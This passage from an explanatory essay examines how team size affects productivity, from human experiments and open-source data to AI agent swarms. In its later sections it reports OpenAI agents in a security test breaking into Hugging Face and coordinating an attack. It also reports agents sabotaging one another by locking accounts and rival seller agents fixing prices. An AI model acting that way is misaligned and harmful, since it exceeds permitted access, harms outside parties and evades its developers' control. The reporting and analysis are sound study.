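The psychologist Ivan Steiner described such shortfalls in 1972 with a simple equation:

Actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

He divided process loss into lost motivation and lost coordination. People in a group may pull less hard because nobody will notice, or pull as hard as they can but at slightly different moments.

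In 1979, Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins separated lost motivation from poor coordination by asking students to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore blindfolds and headphones, so the researchers could make them believe that others were shouting too. Students who wrongly believed they were in a group of six made 74% as much noise as when they thought they were alone. Since nobody else was shouting, poor coordination can't explain the drop. Real groups of six reached only 36% of their potential. Lost motivation therefore accounts for 26 percentage points of the loss, and poor coordination, such as voices that don't peak together, accounts for the other 38.

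Steiner also pointed out that the task determines whose effort counts. When a group of hikers has to cross a mountain together, the slowest member sets the pace, and a larger group is more likely to include someone very slow. When one person's success is enough, as in the search for a lost dog, a larger group is more likely to include someone very good or very lucky. Adding people can therefore hurt in one task and help in another, even if nobody's motivation changes.

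### Avoiding 50 million conversations

Frederick Brooks managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. New programmers need time to learn the work, and the people who train them get less done. Everyone also has more colleagues to keep informed, since N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or about 50 million for 10,000 people. If every pair talked for five minutes once a month, each person would spend 833 hours a month talking, more than the roughly 730 hours in a month.

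Brooks called his own law an outrageous oversimplification. Each person needs training only once, so a project that runs for years can make up the lost time. But in an 88-hour contest, where each person has about 29 working hours, 10,000 people might spend most of their time learning what the problem is.

Organisations avoid most of the conversations by using a hierarchy. Suppose 10,000 people form groups of ten, the leaders of those groups form groups of ten, and so on up to a single group at the top. If people talk only within their groups, the number of pairs who talk falls from 49,995,000 to 49,995.

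The hierarchy reduces how much people have to communicate, but it also loses information, because two people in distant branches can reach each other only through six intermediaries. If each one passes on 90% of what matters, about half of it arrives. Tran and Kiela found the same kind of loss when agents hand work to one another.

*A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* treats hierarchy as a way to balance these gains and costs. It assumes that a group's output grows as its size raised to some power, which may be above 1 for small groups and 1 or below for larger ones. Under that assumption, an organisation benefits from keeping its working groups small and connecting them through leaders.

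A hierarchy helps only if the work divides along the same lines as the people. Engineers arrange this through modular design. They agree early on how the parts will fit together, and then each group builds its own part. A kettle maker doesn't need to consult the power company, because both already know the voltage and the shape of the plug. This is much harder for an unsolved problem in mathematics, because nobody knows at the outset what the parts are.

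### Mapping a typhoon with up to 32 people

*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016) describes one of the more realistic experiments on team size, based on work that volunteers really do. In December 2012, the Standby Task Force, a volunteer organisation, searched tweets about a typhoon in the Philippines for reports of damage, which it mapped for the United Nations. Mao, Mason and colleagues gave nearly the same tweets to 47 teams of people recruited online. The teams had 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 members and one hour. They could chat and edit a shared list of events, but nobody told them how to organise themselves.

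The researchers scored each team from 0 to 1, combining the share of its reports that were correct with the share of 49 known events it found. Larger teams scored higher. The gain from adding people seemed to shrink as teams grew, but the slowdown was too small to rule out chance. Many members of the larger teams complained that there were too many people to coordinate and that smaller teams would have done better, but the smaller teams had lower total output.

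People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone. They also moved to easier work. They spent about half as much time classifying events and about 50% more time discarding irrelevant tweets, which takes a single click, so someone counting only clicks might have missed the change.

To measure what teamwork added, Mao and colleagues pooled the reports of people who had worked alone and scored each pool as if a team had written it. Small pools generally beat real teams of similar size. But pool scores peaked at about eight person-hours and then fell, because an event can be misreported in many ways and each added person contributed more errors. Real teams of 16 or more averaged 0.535, against 0.348 for pools of at least 16 people.

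This looks like a coordination gain, but it has two weaknesses. Only 18 people worked alone, so the researchers could not build a pool to match a team of 32. And nobody cleaned up the pools. The lone workers found more of the real events than the teams did, so one editor who removed duplicates and mistakes might have closed much of the gap. (Google's tests of independent agents had a similar problem, because a program joined the agents' outputs without choosing among them.)

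The largest teams also scored about as well in one hour as the real volunteers had in twelve, but the scoring favored the experimental teams. The researchers built their list of known events from what those teams had found, so the volunteers got no credit for events that only they had noticed.

### Two answers from the same website

Researchers can study much larger groups in open-source software, because sites such as GitHub record every change each contributor makes. Two teams at ETH Zurich used these records and reached opposite conclusions.

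*How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) compared the number of people active in a project over five days with the number of changes they made. On average, output grew as the number of people to the power 4/3, so twice as many people made about 2.5 times as many changes. Ingo Scholtes and two colleagues then studied larger projects and found that output per person fell steeply as the team grew. The exponents quoted in Maillart and Sornette's 2016 reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, imply that doubling a team in Scholtes's data raised its total output by only 10% to 19%. In the terms used for agents, λ is 1.33 in the first study and between 0.14 and 0.25 in the second.

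Even if the higher figure is right, it doesn't have to come from teamwork. Sornette and colleagues suggested two explanations and didn't try to decide between them. Contributors may inspire and help one another, or a larger group may simply be more likely to include an exceptionally productive person. Suppose one programmer in a hundred produces 100 units of work and the rest produce one each. A group of five usually has no such person and produces 5 units. A group of 100 will probably have at least one, and with exactly one it produces 199. The larger group has 20 times as many people and produces about 40 times as much, even if nobody in it helps anyone else.

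Both sides came to attribute their disagreement to the choice of projects. Most of Sornette's projects had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. Maillart and Sornette accepted that their result holds only up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time. That would have settled the disagreement, with each new member helping a small group but hurting a large one.

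In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this explanation by applying each side's method to the other side's projects. The table shows how many projects had output that grew faster than team size.

| | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's method | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Scholtes's method | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |

Each side's method mostly produced results that supported that side, whichever projects it was applied to, so the choice of projects explains only a small part of the dispute.

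Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. Sornette's side had calculated a separate slope for each 250-day period and kept only those that differed from zero with high statistical confidence. This removed many low slopes and raised the average. Scholtes's side had included the first days of each project, when a few founders often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes a tiny team look very productive and every later, larger team look worse by comparison. Correcting for both biases and using all the projects reduced the disagreement from 99 percentage points to 49.

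The rest may come from how each side counted a team. Scholtes included everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, so someone who fixed one typo in March still counted toward the team's size in November without adding to that week's output. Sornette counted only people active in the same five days. Just before a release, more people are active and each probably does more, which would look like a benefit of size even if the deadline caused both. Gut and Goldman didn't test whether the length of these windows matters.

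*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, falls between the two extremes. It covers 201 projects, chosen to represent every range of team size from 2 to 1,711. Scholtes was one of the researchers, so the study isn't quite neutral. Doubling a team reduced output per person by 22% to 30%, depending on the measure of output. Total output therefore grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.56, which puts λ between 0.49 and 0.64. If that held for larger teams, 10,000 people would do 2.2 to 2.8 times as much as 2,000.

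This is close to Ord's 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of agents, but the similarity may mean little, because the figure for people measures how much code they changed and the figure for agents measures how soon they reached a score. The estimate for people also assumes that they edit as much of one another's code in a large team as in a small one. Only six of the projects had more than 871 members. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the differences in productivity, so other factors, such as who is on the team, matter far more.

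Paid work may differ again. Luigi Lavazza and colleagues analyzed commercial software projects and in most cases found no statistically reliable gain or loss from size, according to Gut and Goldman.

### Why economists can't pin down λ

Economists need λ for a whole country's research, and most of them estimate it from a model that Jones (1995) introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In its usual form,

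Growth rate of technology = θ × I^λ / A^β

where I is the amount of research, A is the level of technology and θ is a constant. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. A country that doubles its number of researchers can therefore be disappointed for two reasons. The researchers may get in one another's way, which means a low λ, or the easy discoveries may have run out, which means a high β.

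History is very bad at telling these apart. Between 1948 and 2014, research in the United States grew by about 5.2% a year and productivity by 1.4%. When both grow steadily, the model implies only that

λ / β = growth of technology / growth of research

which is about 0.27 here. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.7 fits as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.8. To separate them, one would need periods in which research jumped or collapsed while technology stayed where it was, and the United States has had few of those.

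Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found in *Estimating Idea Production* that the two series move together so closely that 67 years of data are worth about three independent observations. Their best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 2.9, so the data are compatible with extra researchers adding nothing or adding far more than their share.

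Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined many studies in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* and found a lower average estimate of λ, around 0.2. They also found some evidence that journals favour certain results. The estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research by the amount of labour, which is the measure closest to a headcount. If λ were 0.2 for a single team, 10,000 people would do only 6.3 times as much work as one person, and 1.4 times as much as 2,000.

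It is hard to believe that 10,000 researchers are worth six, but that figure comes from an average across economies, which reflects more than crowding. Erdil and colleagues note that the last researcher a country hires may be less able than the average one, which lowers the estimate even if nobody duplicates anyone's work. Economists also often can't tell which research to count. Some wanted to use the price of light but gave up because lamps got cheaper thanks to work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't add up all the relevant research.

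Matching economists' estimates lends little support to Ord's range for agents, because almost any value between 0 and 1 would match some of them. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how well research can run in parallel.

### Small teams, large teams and new ideas

The amount of work a team does is only part of what matters for an open problem, since a team may produce a great deal without having the idea it needs. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans looked at this in *Nature* in 2019, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They measured how far a piece of work displaced what came before it:

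Disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the sources. A paper scores close to 1 if later works cite it instead of its sources, and close to −1 if they always cite it together with its sources.

Small teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. The pattern also appeared when the same scientists worked in teams of different sizes, so it doesn't just reflect the kind of person who joins a large team. But teams choose their problems. Speculative ideas rarely get large teams, and a team may be large because the idea already exists and the remaining work needs many people. The pattern therefore doesn't show that splitting a large team would make it more original.

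In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge invited anyone reading his blog to help find a new proof of a known theorem about patterns that must appear in a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses. He asked people to post small, half-formed thoughts rather than work alone for long. The Polymath project had essentially succeeded after about six weeks. Gowers and the writer Michael Nielsen counted about 800 mathematical comments from 27 people, totalling 170,000 words.

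Gowers had wondered whether mathematics on a massive scale was possible, but 27 people is not a massive group, and a few of them did most of the work. Gut and Goldman describe a measure that accounts for such unevenness, the *effective team size*, which equals the headcount if everyone contributes equally and is smaller otherwise. If one person in a group of 100 does half the work and the others share the rest evenly, the effective size is about 20. Anyone who reports that 10,000 people or agents worked on something should ideally report the effective size too.

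The project may have stayed small because few people were interested, so it doesn't prove that a hundred equally keen experts would have hindered one another. But the method would have worked poorly with thousands. A participant could read all 170,000 words in about 11 hours. If 10,000 people had each written as much as the average participant, they would have produced 63 million words, which would have taken about two working years to read.

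A later Polymath project fits the pattern that Wu, Wang and Evans found. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie less than 70 million apart. A Polymath group improved his argument step by step and brought the gap down to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that reduced it to 600, and the group used his idea to reach 246. The group was very good at improving a method but supplied neither of the two main ideas. But this is only one case, and mathematicians outside the group vastly outnumbered those in it.

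### How 3,000 physicists found one particle

The search for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964, is probably the best example of thousands of people solving a hard problem together. Two large collaborations at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced the particle's discovery in July 2012. The paper from one of them, ATLAS, had nearly 3,000 authors.

The ATLAS collaborators could work together because the work was unusually easy to divide into separate parts. The detector is 46 metres long and has layers that each measure something different about the particles from a collision. Institutes in dozens of countries built parts of these layers to agreed specifications, so a group making sensors for the innermost layer seldom had to consult the one making chambers for the outermost. The data were even easier to divide, because one collision doesn't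 affect the next and computers around the world could process them separately.

The collaboration also divided the analysis, so few of its 3,000 members worked on the same thing on the same day. One group looked for Higgs bosons that had decayed into two photons, another for those that had decayed into four electrons or muons, and others for other decays. The collaboration then combined their results statistically. A small group wrote the first draft of each analysis, and the other members could criticise it before publication.

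Even so, the discovery came 20 years after the collaboration formed. Physicists had to design the detector, then build it, then wait for the accelerator to produce enough collisions. More analysts could not have shortened that wait. ATLAS is closer to Gustafson's case than to Amdahl's, because its thousands of members made a much larger experiment possible but probably did much less to shorten any given step.

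CERN also split people into separate teams. The second collaboration, CMS, had about as many people and built a different detector, and each group analysed its own data so that it could check the other's result. Wang and colleagues recommended a similar split for agents after ten teams of ten beat one team of 100, though CERN did it for reliability rather than speed.

Nobody ran a third collaboration with 600 physicists to find out how much later it would have seen the same particle. Companies and governments have employed far larger groups, but they too assemble each group once, for one job, with whatever people and money they have. Among the studies of people described here, only the typhoon experiment randomly assigned people to teams of different sizes and gave every team the same task. A group of 10,000 would be more than 300 times the size of its largest team. Comparing 2,000 people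 with 10,000 on one hard problem would be very expensive, and no one has done it.

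## Why might AI agents coordinate better than people?

Patel suggested to Brown that the parallelisation penalty might be small partly because agents are better than people at collaborating. This is plausible, since a developer can copy an agent but not an employee, and agents read quickly and have no careers to protect. But some of these advantages shrink in a team of 10,000, and others depend on how developers train and instruct the agents.

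### What a copy brings with it

Patel argued in a 2025 essay on fully automated companies that being easy to copy would give AI workers an advantage. A company today can hire only so many outstanding engineers. If its best engineer were an AI, the company could make a million copies, each with the same skills and judgement.

Agents already have part of this advantage. A model's abilities lie in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and all agents running on the same model share those weights. When OpenAI moved its Navier–Stokes agents to a further-trained version of the model, they all benefited from the extra training without having to learn individually. The ten-thousandth agent is also as able as the first, whereas the last researcher a country hires may be less able than the average one.

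But the weights normally stay fixed while agents work, so whatever an agent learns during a run exists only as text. The agent can send other agents a message, which usually leaves out most of the details. Or the developer can *fork* the agent, which means starting new agents from a copy of its whole context. Anthropic notes that developers can fork agents at will, but that passing on context takes an agent about as much work as acting on it.

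Forking would have added little computation to the Navier–Stokes run. Copying 100,000 tokens into the contexts of 10,000 agents would have required them to read a billion tokens, compared with the 130 billion they wrote. Forking would also avoid one of the causes of Brooks's law, which is that people have to stop work to train newcomers. A forked agent doesn't need that training because it starts with everything the original has found out, including the approaches that failed.

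The newsletter Pathways AI argues that learning through text has limits because much expertise is tacit. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to list the signs, and even careful interviews with experts fail to bring out most of what they know. People build up this knowledge through practice, but today's agents can build up only as much as fits in their context. A fork therefore copies everything the agent learned on the job, but that is less than a person would have learned.

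Forking also can't combine what different agents know. One agent's context can be copied to 10,000 others, but 10,000 contexts of 100,000 tokens add up to a billion tokens, a thousand times what a million-token context can hold. Agents that have learned different things still have to summarise them for one another, as people do. Even then, kashif, mhassanch and colleagues (2026) note in *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* that mixing agents' contexts through communication doesn't automatically improve performance. Forking an agent also spreads any mistaken assumptions in its context.

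Pathways AI predicts that developers will get around this by updating each copy's weights with what it has learned, perhaps every night, and then merging the copies by averaging their weights. Merging models this way often preserves much of what each one learned. If it worked for agents, a team could pool its experience without writing it down. But models tend to forget older knowledge as updates pile up, and they need many examples to learn from, so this is still only a prospect.

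### Fast readers with fast-writing colleagues

A person would need about 11 hours to read the comments in the first Polymath project. The comments would fit easily into a million-token context, and an agent could read them within minutes.

But the other agents also write quickly. If all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents worked for the full 88 hours, together they wrote about 410,000 tokens a second, enough to fill a million-token context in two and a half seconds.

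AI agents can keep up with more colleagues than people can if they outpace people by more in reading than in writing. Suppose an agent reads 100 times as fast as a person and writes nine times as fast, which is roughly what Patel's conversion implies for writing. It can then keep up with about 11 times as many colleagues, because those colleagues also write nine times as fast. If a person can follow everything that 20 people write, an agent can follow about 220 agents, still far short of 10,000.

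Agents have an advantage over people in reading messages, as long as they send each message only to those who need it. The Navier–Stokes agents sent an average of 270 messages each. If each message went to one recipient and contained 500 tokens, an agent received an average of about 100,000 words during the run. A person would need six and a half hours to read that, more than a fifth of the 29 working hours in such a contest, while an agent would need very little time. But if every message had gone to every agent, the team would have had to read 13.5 trillion tokens, about 100 times as many as it wrote.

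*Multi agent*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, recommends separate agents for independent tasks, such as reviewing different documents. It advises keeping short tasks and steps that depend on one another in the main agent. This caution suggests that handoffs between agents have drawbacks even though agents read quickly.

### Learning to work with others

In August 2025 Epoch AI predicted that developers would train models to coordinate instead of writing detailed rules for how agents should work together. At the time, Anthropic's Research feature relied on prompts that set the agents' roles, such as adding citations, and how many agents to start. Epoch AI compared these prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase people once added to their questions to get better answers, until later training made it unnecessary.

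Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some models among other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Messages had disrupted OpenAI's earlier models, and Brown called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". In this training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the tasks are easier with help, the model can learn when to ask a question and when to ignore a message. According to 许, Brown says that agents now divide up work, review it and form hierarchies by themselves.

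Agents seem to collaborate even when nobody asks them to. During training, OpenAI saw rare cases in which agents without messaging tools found ways to collaborate, and it believes this came from multi-agent training. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's statement.

The best-documented case of agents organising themselves happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that one agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments. Other agents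 passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. When the message board got too crowded, two agents separately thought of personal mailboxes, and others copied them. The rules didn't always work. One agent announced an important step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody replied. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, but finds it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

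Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, had expected people to design organisations for agents as carefully as they would build a company. The incident and the Navier–Stokes run changed his mind. He now writes in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that organising work is just another thing AI can learn to do. Codex started three agents when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for an article, and thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences.

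Mollick's examples show that agents can organise themselves, but not that they do it better than a human designer would. Neither example included a comparison with a designed organisation. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI's researchers also used Codex to carry ideas between groups. Anthropic compared self-organised and designed teams on a smaller scale, with up to 80 agents per team building a computer game over 12 hours. It told some teams to organise themselves, gave others fixed roles and appointed a chief executive in the rest. How a team was organised made little difference, but the model its agents ran on made a big one. That fits Mollick's view, although the games were bad under all three arrangements.

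### Do copies have rivals?

Much of management exists because employees have their own goals, which economists call the principal–agent problem. Mollick argues that agents have far less of this problem because they don't compete for promotions or defend their own areas of control. Students also shouted less loudly in groups because they were less motivated, a loss that agents avoid if they work as hard in a large team as they do alone.

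Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* suggests that OpenAI had rewarded agents for the success of their whole team. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving its own task, and four teammates have a 30% chance each. Helping them would raise their chances to 50% each but lower its own to 20%. An agent rewarded only for its own success would lose by helping, but one rewarded for the number of tasks its team solves would gain, because the expected number rises from 1.8 to 2.2.

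OpenAI hasn't published how it divides rewards, so this is a guess. A commenter on the post proposes another explanation, that agents trained as subagents learn to follow other agents' instructions even when doing so lowers their own score. The evidence is mixed. Some agents took risks after other agents pressured them, while some volunteered. One weighed the benefit to the group against the risk to its own task and decided not to take part.

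Under either explanation, the agents cooperated because of how OpenAI trained them. A developer who rewarded each agent only for its own success could easily train agents that keep useful findings to themselves. Rewarding the whole team also has a problem, because each agent's reward then depends on its colleagues' luck. If every agent has an even chance of success, that luck typically changes the team's number of successes by about 1 in a team of five and about 50 in a team of 10,000, while the agent's own success adds 1 in either team. In the large team, an agent could learn almost nothing from the reward about whether its own work had helped.

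Instructions can also turn copies against one another. Anthropic told three agents running on the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and didn't mention the other agents. With every model it tested, the agents soon began to sabotage one another, for example by locking each other's accounts. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but with two older models most ended by force or never settled. The Navier–Stokes agents probably had fewer reasons to fight, since those in a group were working on the same problem.

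Agents with competing goals can also cooperate when they benefit from it. In another of Anthropic's tests, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. They began to fix prices almost immediately when given a private channel, and without one they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. A developer who wants agents to share their findings may therefore need to make sharing worthwhile for them, much as an employer does.

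### How 1,000 agents agreed on a letter

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) seems to show directly that agents can coordinate in larger groups than people can. In the experiment, agents chose between two meaningless options, the letters k and z, with half starting on each. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of every other agent's current choice and asked it to choose a letter. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. The group succeeded once every agent had the same letter.

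For nearly all the models, one formula described the choices well:

Chance of choosing k = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × m)]

Here m is k's lead over z as a share of the group, so a 60–40 split gives 0.2. Tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0, agents are equally likely to choose k or z. If β is 1, they join a 60% majority about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. If β is 3.5, they join it 80% of the time, so it keeps growing.

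Getting every last agent to agree is harder in a larger group. When all the others have chosen k, an agent still picks z with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and this number falls below one only when

β > ½ × ln N

The threshold is about 3.5 for 1,000 agents and 4.6 for 10,000. But for most models β fell as the group grew, so at some size the group could no longer agree in any reasonable time. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, though they ran GPT-4 Turbo only once at that size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

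The researchers compared these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many stable relationships a person can maintain. The usual figure is 150, but they used about 200, and the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) gives 150 to 250 for informal human groups. The comparison is unfair because maintaining relationships differs greatly from choosing a letter, and people in informal groups don't get a complete list of everyone's opinions before each decision. A thousand people with such a list might well agree within minutes, given that concert audiences can clap in time without one.

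All of these models are now old. Itkin (2026) repeated the test with newer ones in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* and found no size limit for Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek. GPT-4o's limit also disappeared when he told it how many agents supported each letter. That suggests the older models were misreading long lists, although De Marzo and colleagues had seen no major differences between models in simple counting tasks.

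"No limit" means something weaker in Itkin's test, because he checked only whether β stays above 1, which is enough for a lasting majority to form. DeepSeek's β was about 1.9 at every group size. According to the formula, about 97% of a very large group would settle on the same letter at that value, which is enough for most purposes, but only groups of up to about 45 would quickly become unanimous.

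A harder version of the task gave much worse results. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents could settle on a number from 0 to 50 that one of them had initially proposed. Only 41.6% of the groups succeeded within 50 rounds, even though every agent was trying to cooperate. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of 16. Most of the groups that failed ran out of time. The agents ran on two small models, and groups using the larger one succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the smaller. The task may also have been harder than De Marzo's, in which one agent moved at a time, because agents that all move at once can keep adjusting to each other without agreeing.

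Ordinary software can fix much of this. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agents often fail to agree where a suitable algorithm would guarantee agreement, and that adding such an algorithm restores agreement when every agent can communicate with every other. For a choice as arbitrary as k or z, a harness could pick one at random and announce it to 10,000 agents. Limits on spontaneous agreement therefore matter mainly when nobody has given the agents a way to decide.

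Agents can also agree on the wrong answer, as groups in Anthropic's hiring test often did when choosing a candidate. On an open problem, agreeing too early can do harm even when the idea is good, because if all 10,000 agents follow the first promising approach, they leave the others untried. Instructions to start with different approaches, like those Park and colleagues gave, make this less likely.

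## Where do large teams of agents lose their effort?

Large teams lose effort when agents wait for one another, undo one another's work or spend a long time settling small matters. Developers have cut much of the waiting and undoing by redesigning the harness. Shared mistakes are harder to remove, because adding copies of a model doesn't correct an error that every copy makes.

### Twenty agents with the output of two or three

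Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, has published unusually frank accounts of getting hundreds of agents to write one program together. In its first big project, a web browser, all the agents at first had equal status and picked their own tasks from a shared file. An agent that wanted to change the file had to take a *lock*, which kept the others out until the agent released it.

Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some held locks for too long or forgot to release them, and others changed the file without taking a lock. In terms of the power law, their λ was between 0.23 and 0.37, below Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7. Amdahl's formula gives the same speed-up if 30% to 47% of the work is serial. Building a browser doesn't require that much waiting, so the lock probably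 caused most of it.

The programmer kiankyars (2026) saw something similar with six agents building a database program. Of their 154 *commits*, which are sets of changes saved to the shared code, 84 only claimed tasks, released them or cleared up old locks. (Such commits are tiny, so they probably took much less than half of the agents' time.)

Cursor then removed the locks. Agents could read the file freely, but their changes failed if another agent had altered the file since they read it. This reduced the waiting, but with nobody responsible for the whole browser, agents avoided the difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so they could work for long periods without making progress.

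### Planners who don't code and workers who don't talk

Giving agents separate roles solved most of this, though not at the first attempt. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes one version in which a planner wrote the whole plan in advance, and all the agents had to wait for the slowest worker. In the next version, one agent planned, handed out tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. It had too much to do, and it sometimes stopped launching workers or declared the project finished when it wasn't.

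In the design Cursor settled on, a planner splits the job into parts and can hand each part to another planner, which may split it again. Workers carry out single tasks on their own copies of the code. They never communicate with one another, and each sends one report to the planner that set the task. This kind of hierarchy saves large organisations millions of conversations.

Cursor also removed two checkpoints. One was an agent that inspected all work before merging it, which left hundreds of workers waiting. The other was a rule that the code had to be free of errors before every commit, so one small mistake could stop the whole project while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor now accepts a small, steady number of errors and expects an agent to fix them before a release. That works for a browser but not for a proof, which has to be free of errors.

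Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak of the browser project, with about 300 on each machine. Each machine ran its own copy of the harness, so the agents may have worked as about seven teams of 300 rather than one team of 2,000.

Cursor wanted to learn whether ten times as much computing would produce ten times as much useful work. Lin says the final design scales linearly in tokens, which means twice as many agents write about twice as much. But he doesn't compare how quickly the browser progressed with different numbers of agents, so the useful work may have grown more slowly than the number of tokens.

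### Rebuilding SQLite from its manual

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes a later experiment that gives a better idea of how much of a team's output can be waste. Cursor gave its old harness and a new one the same task, models and time limits. The agents had to rebuild the database program SQLite in the programming language Rust, using only SQLite's 835-page manual. Cursor graded the results on millions of database queries with known answers, without telling the agents about this test.

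With the model Grok 4.5, the old harness produced 68,000 commits in just under two hours, before Cursor paused the run. It also produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when agents make incompatible changes to the same file. One file had 7,771 conflicts and 1,173 agents working on it. Gunther's formula describes this kind of situation.

The new harness made commits about 70 times more slowly, had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and had passed 80% of the test by then. Commits per second measure how busy the agents are, and the busier run failed. Lin puts the new system's peak at about 1,000 commits a second, but at the pace he gives, the Grok run needed about two hours to make its first 1,000 commits.

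Cursor had made a series of changes to the harness:

| What went wrong | What Cursor changed |
|---|---|
| Two planners unknowingly designed the same component in different ways | Planners keep design decisions to themselves and make sure that no two parts of the job settle the same question |
| Two planners kept reversing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the code refers to them |
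| Workers overwrote conflicting changes or abandoned their own | A neutral agent resolves the conflict |
| Popular files grew huge | Workers flag the file, and an outside agent splits it up while the others wait |
| Agents left central code alone even when it needed changing | Agents may break it on purpose if they leave a comment explaining why |

The duplicated designs added a lot of code. The old Grok run divided the program into 54 packages, three of them for SQL, the language of database queries. The new run used nine packages. With Claude Fable 5 as planner, both harnesses eventually passed the whole test, but the old one's program had 64,305 lines of code and the new one's had 9,908. About 85% of the old program was therefore unnecessary.

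The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives the cost of each combination of models:

| Planner | Workers | Old harness | New harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | 97%, 19,013 lines | 100%, 4,645 lines | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | paused | 80% after four hours, later 100% | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | 100%, 64,305 lines | 100%, 9,908 lines | $2,234 |
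| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | between 11% and 77% after four hours | between 73% and 85% after four hours, later 100% | $10,565 |

The workers in the GPT-5.5 run cost $9,373, while those in the Opus run cost $411. The GPT-5.5 run also used far more tokens to reach the same result, 14.7 billion compared with 2.6 billion, according to figures from The Decoder, which nonetheless attributes the cost difference almost entirely to price. Two teams in the same harness can therefore differ nearly sixfold in the effort they need, which makes headcount an even poorer guide to what a team can do.

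The comparison is strong evidence that a better harness can remove most collisions. It doesn't show which changes mattered, because Cursor made them all at once, and Cursor didn't vary the number of agents. The improvements may also depend on the model. Cursor had wanted to use OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but agents running on it fell into runaway spirals that no other model had produced, and Cursor had no time to rewrite the prompts.

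### One piece of bone meal

In the autumn of 2026, agents playing the game Minecraft showed caution like that of Cursor's first coding agents. Y Combinator Labs, which belongs to a start-up investor, and the start-up Olam Labs gave 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation in the game, where players gather materials, build shelters and avoid monsters at night. Four of the agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*.

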